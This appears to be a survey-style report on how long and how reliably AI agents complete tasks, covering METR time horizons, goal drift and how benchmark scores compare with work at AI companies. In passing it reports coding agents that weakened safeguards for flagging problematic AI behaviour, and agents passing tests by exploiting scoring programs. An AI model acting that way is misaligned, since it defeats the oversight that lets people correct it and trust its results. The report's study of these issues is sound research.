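| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
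|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower k is therefore better for long tasks and worse for short ones. The new curve fits the data about as well as METR's, but its estimate of the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time is one-twentieth of METR's. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability, a level that much useful work requires.

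Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that these curves are not enough to tell whether the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 90% chance. An agent will complete 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. Its failure rate seems to drop from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second, even though it is constant within every task. The failure rate could even rise during each task and still produce the same curve.

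The survival analysis also assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open reasoning models. In all four, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. The longer lists the models had to search seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. Accuracy on short tasks may therefore overstate how well an agent will do in the early stages of a large plan.

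### Whether agents use their full abilities

Agents may also do worse in larger tasks because they don't fully apply the abilities they have. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, scored this as follows:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

If random choices produce a 15 cm tower, and the agent builds a 17 cm tower when its abilities would allow 18 cm, it scores 0.67. A less able agent that does its best scores 1, so the score separates effort from skill. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of the same name doesn't make this distinction.

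Everitt and colleagues gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic three to five virtual blocks to arrange into towers. In some tasks the models had to measure the blocks first. Each measurement had a typical error of 10%, but averaging 16 would cut that to 2.5%. The researchers separately tested skills such as measuring, comparing arrangements and building, then simulated how well each model would do if it fully used all of them.

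Most models did not use their full abilities, especially when gathering information, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and built a poor arrangement anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap between its performance and its abilities but did not close it.

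The models may have been balancing the task against other goals from their training, such as keeping answers short. Most of them dated from 2024, and none used extended reasoning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cautions that repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability, and looks for plans in a model's internal activity as well as testing its behaviour.

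Skimping on information is particularly harmful in large plans because later steps depend on that information. If the profit agent surveys 20 customers when it would have surveyed 500 for a stand-alone study, it might build a factory for a battery that few people want.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

An agent that fails in the same way every time poses a different problem from one that fails unpredictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts at the same task, and variance, which isn't:

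error = bias² + variance

Incoherence here means the share of total error that comes from variance. The profit agent's error is all bias if it always chooses the same wrong supplier, but much of it is variance if it chooses a different wrong supplier each time.

Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models tasks such as science questions, programming problems and safety questionnaires, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate, so the pattern isn't only due to hard questions taking longer. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the result for the hardest questions was noisier.

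Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they measure incoherence as the share of error due to variance, so it can rise while an agent becomes less erratic. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, incoherence rises from 40% to 67%. The tasks also had clear targets, and the researchers worry that bias would dominate if the training objective were wrong. An agent that had learned to raise reported profit, for example, could do so very consistently.

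Averaging several answers makes an agent more consistent. In a test with o4-mini, averaging 32 answers to the same question reduced variance by a factor of about 32 and left bias unchanged. An agent usually can't run a political campaign 32 times, but it can draft 32 plans and compare them before acting. If the agent has the wrong goal, the extra consistency makes it more effective at pursuing that goal.

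### Goal drift

A long plan also requires an agent to keep pursuing the same goal. Arike and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by having models trade stocks in a simulation. They gave the models competing objectives or had them spend long periods on instrumental goals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could keep closely to its assigned goal for up to 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words), while GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested. All the models drifted to some extent, more often by failing to sell unsuitable stocks than by making bad trades.

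More recent agents resist pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a similar study, reports that agents that had to maximize a fictional hedge fund's profits kept to this goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when they continued from the records of a weaker agent that had already drifted. A company that uses a cheap model for routine work and a better one for difficult decisions could have this problem. *Inherited Goal Drift* also points out that drift currently offers some protection, since an agent that can't keep to a goal will struggle to carry out a long deception.

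Drift is hard to measure in real work because good plans change too. If the profit agent drops its campaign after an election, it may have drifted from its goal or responded sensibly to the result. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that there is still no standard way to distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* proposes training a second agent to detect and correct drift during the work. Drift is difficult to detect because each step can look reasonable on its own. The profit agent might fund a safety study to persuade the committee's chair, hire staff to publicize the study, and then judge the staff by their press coverage. A year later, it might be choosing projects for the coverage they attract, whether or not they increase profit.

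## How long a task AI agents can complete

Uncorrected mistakes, hasty information-gathering and goal drift all make long tasks harder for an agent than short ones. METR measures their combined effect with the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

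*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to about 30 hours. All are checkable, meaning a program can score the result quickly.

| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names |
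| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a mistake in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write a program to do it |
| 8 hours | Rewrite part of a program that tests trading strategies, so that it runs about 30 times faster on graphics chips |

METR first pays professionals with relevant skills to attempt the tasks, and times them. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating. If one person takes an hour and another takes nine, the geometric mean is three hours, while the ordinary average is five. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the 2025 study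 succeeded, and failed attempts don't count towards a task's length.

Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six to eight times each, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR's staff also look for attempts that passed by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time, so that each doubling of a task's length counts as an equal step:

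chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 1/2. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer fits h and β to each agent's results separately, giving less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, h was 59 minutes and β was about 1, so doubling a task's length halved the odds of success. The odds were even at an hour, 2 to 1 at half an hour, and 4 to 1 (80%) at a quarter of an hour.

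Finally, METR reads the horizon off the curve. The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at success rate p = h × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(1/β)

### What the hours refer to

A 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a whole program in one go.

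The person in the comparison is also new to the project, like a freelance contractor on the first day. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. If the same ratio applied elsewhere, a task at the limit of a 27-hour horizon would take an experienced insider between 1.5 and 5.4 hours.

Daniel Filan raised a different problem in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. Two tasks can take people equally long even though one seems harder. Someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may need only a couple of minutes, about as long as other people need to multiply 67 by 34. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of its measure as far as possible. Models could already answer science questions that few people can, but they still failed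 at ordinary jobs with many steps, and the time a person needs more closely reflects the number of actions a job requires. A time horizon is therefore a better guide to how well an agent plans and carries out tasks than to the depth of its knowledge.

An agent with a two-hour horizon has a better than even chance at some two-hour tasks and a worse than even chance at others. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. All the attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and had the success rates that METR's type of curve predicts.

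This limits what an agent can gain by trying again. Suppose it always completes a third of tasks, never completes another third, and completes each of the rest half the time. Its overall success rate is 50%, and three attempts at each task raise that to 62.5%. If it had an even chance at every task, three attempts would raise the rate to 87.5%. But failures that recur on the same tasks are easier to plan around. A manager who has learned which jobs the profit agent can't do can give them to someone else.

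### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, leading agents had a 50% horizon of about an hour. GPT-2, released in 2019, could answer questions that take a person a few seconds, such as which of several files probably contains a password. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. Steady doubling fitted the results much better than a straight line.

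In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. These revisions shifted many of the estimates.

| Model | Horizon on the original tasks | Horizon on the revised tasks | 95% interval on the revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 7 minutes |
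| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 1.6 hours | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

On the revised tasks, older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, so growth looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 on the original tasks, and since 2024 it was 89 days, compared with 109. Since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR hadn't retested the oldest models. Both sets of tasks show fast growth, but as Zhao points out, they share 155 tasks, so they provide weaker support than two separate tests would.

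The best models soon became too good for the revised tasks as well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to create, since timing three people on each of 40 new 30-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours of expert work.

METR published results on harder tasks that November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new checkable tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the update also included more open-ended work, on which models did worse.

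Doubling every seven months multiplies a horizon by 3.3 in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. At the slower rate, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. Kwa and colleagues had projected that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from 27 hours, agents would reach that level around September 2027.

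A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, slightly longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January for the period since 2024. The November result therefore suggests that the faster growth of recent years has continued, but not that it sped up again in 2026.

### Success rates above 50%

A 50% success rate is enough for some work, such as searching for proofs that a computer can check. An agent that signs supply contracts needs to be more reliable, and the tasks it can complete at a high success rate can be far shorter than those it can complete half the time.

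Claude Opus 4.6 shows how large the gap can be. In February 2026 METR estimated its 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at just over one hour. In March METR corrected a calculation mistake that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. In a research note on the correction and other modelling choices, METR (2026) revised the 50% horizon to 11 hours 59 minutes, while the 80% horizon remained a little over an hour.

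The note also reports how the estimates would change if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, instead of failing a few. Its 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon would almost double. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. The table extends all three curves to higher success rates.

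| Success rate | February estimate | March correction | If it had passed every task under 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours | 12 hours | 9 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour | just over 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 90% | 14 minutes | 15 to 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 95% | 3 minutes | 4 to 6 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 99% | 9 seconds | about 20 seconds | 4 minutes |

The 95% figure ranges from 3 to 22 minutes, depending on a correction to the method and a few failures on easy tasks. It is good evidence that a typical task must be much shorter than 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to be 95% reliable, but it is too imprecise for a manager to decide whether to delegate a five-minute job or a twenty-minute one. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result a lot.

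Even the 80% horizon is uncertain. Other reasonable curves doubled it for recent models and lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. The ratio between the two horizons was about 4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 10 for Opus 4.6. This difference may be mostly noise, because METR got its best predictions for unseen tasks from a version of the formula that uses the same β, and therefore the same ratio, for every model. If the difference is real, newer agents are less dependable relative to their 50% horizon.

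An agent with a short 95% horizon may still do some longer tasks reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that were longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. The 95% horizon describes tasks of a given length in general, so someone who knows which tasks suit the agent can safely delegate much longer ones.

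### Errors in the measurements

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, since different tasks could often halve or double a horizon. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks. Opus 4.6 is especially good at machine-learning tasks that involve making something run better or faster, and a handful of these accounted for most of the difference.

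The human times are also rough. As of January 2026, METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. Across all 228 tasks, Nguyen and Fithian count 29% without a valid measured time. METR compared its estimates with measured times for tasks that had both, and concluded that about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at eight hours might therefore easily take three hours or twenty.

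Errors of this size probably inflate the horizons of the best models. Some tasks rank among the longest only because someone overestimated how long they take, so the tasks with the longest estimates are, on average, shorter than estimated. When METR tried to correct for this, it estimated that the leading horizons should be about 30% lower, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Capping task lengths at eight hours lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%, so a few wild overestimates can't explain the results.

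*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the horizon estimates. Random errors in those times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. But if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from one another, all the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, and the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 could be anything from 5 to 28 hours. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished.

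Doubling times, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, correcting the error turns horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours into 0.5, 1 and 2 hours, and the doubling time stays the same. But an error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, who would have finished them unusually quickly. The labels on long tasks would then be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

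METR's formula assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted unseen tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 of their measures.

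The flat stretch mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The strongest models' results hardly change, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. But they point out that tasks longer than a day could have flat or steep stretches too. If week-long tasks are barely harder for AI than day-long ones, a small improvement could raise the horizon from 27 hours to 100, but if they are much harder, the horizon could stall for a year while agents keep getting better. How long the next doubling will take is therefore harder to predict than the smooth trend suggests.

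### Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the longest time horizon AI agents would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with an 80% chance of at least 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40 hours.

Within weeks, METR estimated a task length of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. A rise that Cotra had expected to take much of the year seemed to have happened almost immediately. In March Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative and guessed that task length would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

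The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the January forecast and far below the March guess. The comparison isn't exact, because the November tasks were new and harder, and agents might have scored higher on tasks like the old ones. Still, a single new record is weak grounds for changing a forecast, even when the long-term trend is clear. The estimate for Opus 4.6 that led Cotra to revise hers had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with almost no progress since Opus 4.5 or with a tenfold leap.

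### What a longer horizon adds to an agent's power

An agent with a longer horizon can do more valuable work. Kwa and colleagues judge that the shortest software projects with economic value of their own take about an hour, and that some eight-hour tasks are substantial projects. With a one-hour horizon, the profit agent could often write a script that collects rivals' prices, while with a 27-hour horizon it could often build and test a whole system for setting its own prices. It could then run that system across thousands of products at little extra cost, so its effect could grow much faster than its horizon.

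How long a task takes a person is a poor measure of its importance. Someone can transfer a company's savings to the wrong account in a minute, and an excellent program that takes 27 hours to write may never be used.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so an agent that can complete the equivalent of three working days of software work might fail at a half-hour negotiation. METR's software tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the 80%-success horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

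### Projects too long for one agent

Changing a law or building a battery factory takes many people months or years, far longer than any time horizon measured for AI agents. Cotra argues that agents may not need a horizon that long, because people can split very long projects into pieces that can be done in parallel.

Shorter tasks are harder to divide. Someone who spends an hour tracking down a fault in a program needs the result of each step to decide on the next, so giving the steps to different people would slow the work down. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognizable parts, but the person working on the rules will keep needing to change the graphics. A month-long project can often benefit from a written design and a division of labour, and nobody would assign a project of several years to one person. For the same reason, METR counts a thousand one-hour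 mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

If every long project could be split this way, agents that consistently completed 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work and others would do the pieces, using written records in place of a shared memory. They would have to be consistent because, as in any long plan, one uncorrected failure could ruin the whole project.

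Cotra doubts that the approach will work completely. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole, and plans and task lists capture only part of that understanding. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs the wider picture might itself take two months. The horizon would then still limit the size of projects, because the planning could be too long a task for an agent even if each piece were short enough. Agents have an advantage here, since they are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams would tolerate.

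Cotra notes that by March 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run), each of which would take one person weeks or months. These projects had unusually precise specifications. People had long ago defined what a correct C compiler does, so agents could test each part separately.

Very long tasks are also hard to measure. If ten engineers can do one engineer's year of work in six weeks, it isn't obvious whether the task is a year long or six weeks long. One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring a task by the time a large team would need, which would count only the steps that must happen one after another.

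In the profit agent's campaign to repeal the fire-safety rule, copies of the agent could simultaneously survey customers, summarize research and draft letters to every legislator. But deciding how to respond when the committee's chair changes position depends on almost everything learned during the campaign so far.

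## How test results carry over to real work

Most tests of AI agents rely on checks that a program can make, so an agent may do worse at a real job than its scores suggest. For example, a program can check that the profit agent has written to every legislator and spelled their names correctly, but not whether the letters will change any votes. An agent may also do better at a real job than in tests, because an employer can give it better tools, more computing power and colleagues who answer its questions.

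### Why scores can be too high

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points to five differences between METR's original tasks and real work, all of which METR had noted itself. A program scores every METR task, and the agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to conserve a limited resource, a single mistake seldom ruins the result, and little changes unless the agent changes it. The campaign to repeal the fire-safety rule differs in all five respects. Rival firms oppose it, the budget is £2 million, one misleading report could lose the chair's trust for good, and an election could replace half the committee.

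METR also used 16 such differences to give a "messiness" score to each task that takes a person at least a minute. In the 2025 study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result. The result is good evidence that agents find messy work harder, although the messier tasks may also have been longer. It is weak evidence of what agents can do now, because the best models in the study had time horizons of only about an hour.

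Most test tasks also come with nearly all the information the agent needs. In real work, a manager who asks why battery returns have gone up may not know that the answer is partly in a warehouse spreadsheet and partly in the memory of an engineer who left in May, so the agent has to find out what information it is missing before it can start.

An agent may even have seen a test's answers during training, and remembering them would raise its score without helping it with a new job. Witkin identified 35 of the groups of related tasks that METR took from its largest collection. Eleven of them had published solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

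An AI agent's work can pass a test and still be unacceptable to people. METR asked maintainers of open-source software to review changes that AI agents had written for a popular coding test (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic checks. A change can fix the reported fault and still be hard to read, or break something that the checks don't cover. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

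Automatic scoring can miss side effects entirely. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). A test that checked only whether the agents had finished their assignments would not have penalized them for doing so.

### Why scores can be too low

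A test measures an agent together with the tools and budget that the testers provide. If the search tool is poor or the agent can keep only a few pages of its earlier work, some of its failures will disappear when an employer provides a better tool or more memory. Employers may also pay for much more computing than testers do. EconoTimes reports that in October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and that the figure at the 90th percentile was $23,000. Few testers could afford to spend that much on every attempt at every task.

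Faulty tasks lower scores too. If one task in ten has a wrong answer key or a missing file, even a perfect agent will score about 90%, so a model that scores 85% is much closer to perfect than it looks.

Agents can also complete longer tasks when people specify the work exactly. In early 2026, METR's estimate of the best 50% time horizon was about 12 hours, but Cotra judged that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on some extremely well-specified software tasks. Employers can therefore get more from agents by writing better specifications, though this is easier for a compiler than for a political campaign.

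Most tests also require agents to work alone, but at work they can get help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months. An agent that needs one correction during such a task fails a test of independent work, but it may still save its user several hours.

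### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, estimated how often agents completed the tasks that the company's researchers gave them without human intervention. EconoTimes gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

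Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. A manager who knew only the average would misjudge how far to trust the agents with either task.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and never improve. If a quarter of the delegated tasks are routine, the agents succeed 22.5% of the time. If researchers learn what the agents are good at and three-quarters of the tasks become routine, the success rate rises to 47.5%. Better delegation alone could therefore produce a rise like the one OpenAI observed.

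Changing habits could also hide progress, if people respond to better agents by giving them harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

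An experiment can avoid the problem by keeping the task the same. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, that is, trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the better model made people about 1.8 times as fast on this task. But this was a small trial of the method, and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure.

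OpenAI's success rates also depend on how it judges outcomes. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge them and left out the uncertain cases. If researchers tend to abandon failed attempts without comment, many failures will have been left out as uncertain, and the success rates will be too high. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The index weights tasks by the human time they take and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A task in which an engineer corrected Claude twice could count as led by Claude but would count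 as a failure in OpenAI's figures, so the two percentages can't show which company's agents are better.

OpenAI's researchers value agents highly despite the failures. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents. An agent that saves three hours on half its tasks is well worth using if a bad attempt takes five minutes to recognize and discard. The profit agent's employer couldn't tolerate bad contracts in the same way, because getting out of a signed contract is expensive.

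### Whether the tests are wrong by a factor of 33

Naam argues that OpenAI's data, and similar data from Google's model card for Gemini 4, contradict forecasts that rely on METR's tests. He converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR time horizons at 80% success and compares these with 80% horizons for work inside the two companies. For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

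The success rates that OpenAI published allow a rough check. METR's formula has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the slope, so two success rates are enough to determine the curve for each month. Taking the middle of each band as 2.8 and 5.7 hours gives these results:

| Horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

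The 16-minute figure is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, although it requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from the 3.6 months that METR reports for its own tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents got much better at long tasks that they had usually failed, but not much more dependable on short ones. Progress at OpenAI therefore looks slower at the 80% horizon, which Naam uses, than at the 50% horizon.

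Naam lists three objections to the argument: the ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals, and some delegated tasks may be impossible.

The objection to the ECI is strong for the largest ratios. In November METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, but at 50% success. For earlier models, METR found that the 50% horizon was about 4 to 10 times as long as the 80% horizon. If the same ratios hold, 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 2.7 to 6.8 hours, which is 14 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That gap is still large, but much smaller than a factor of 133.

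Anthropic's possible lead is harder to assess. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has published less detail than OpenAI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) doesn't supply the missing detail, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But a lead for Anthropic couldn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because these compare test and workplace results for OpenAI's and Google's own models.

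Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap between test results and real work. METR can remove a faulty task from its tests, but a researcher may discover that a task is impossible only by having an agent try it. Suppose 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate are impossible, because the data doesn't exist or the idea can't work. To succeed 80% of the time overall, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest. If each doubling of a task's length halves the ratio of successes to failures, the agent can reach 94% only on tasks a quarter as long as the possible tasks it completes 80% of the time. If 20% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete all the others to reach 80%.

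Short horizons are also hard to measure precisely. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get more difficult for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, and both internal horizons are in that range. If the same is true of workplace tasks, a slightly higher success rate could raise OpenAI's 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 25.

The biggest problem with the comparison is that an hour may not mean the same thing in both sets of data. METR's hours mostly reflect how long tasks take newcomers to a project, while OpenAI's are estimates of human effort and may assume a researcher who already knows the code. On METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and a difference that large would reduce a ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7. OpenAI also counts a task as a success only if nobody intervenes, and researchers sometimes step in because they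 have changed their minds about what they want.

Naam's figures are therefore a good reason not to treat a test horizon as the length of job that an agent can do unsupervised in a company, though they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Naam also reports that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Different definitions of an hour can't explain the widening, since they would affect both months equally. The gap might be widening because the delegated tasks got harder, or because agents are improving more slowly at messy work than at tests.

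### Tasks that need judgment

Tests can come closer to real work if people score the results. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks. They also tested models on tasks that require judgment, which Newsroom America describes. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs but didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

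The designs are improving, however. A year earlier, METR rated models' performance "clearly below the bar", while it rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Presumably, a design can clear that bar and still not be one that METR's researchers would choose to use.

Designing a good evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, thinking of ways a model could cheat, and predicting whether the result would change anyone's mind. A program cannot check whether these things were done well. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A company can train a model on a million programming problems overnight, but may need a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

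Progress is also hard to track on tasks that are slow and expensive to score, and Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on them will remain difficult to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time comes from checkable tasks, and there is no comparable figure for tasks that require judgment.

Researchers at OpenAI describe a similar weakness, according to The Rundown AI. They criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning large amounts of low-quality output. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. As of August, high-level planning made up a tiny share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced, possibly because the agents plan badly or because researchers prefer to make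 those decisions themselves.

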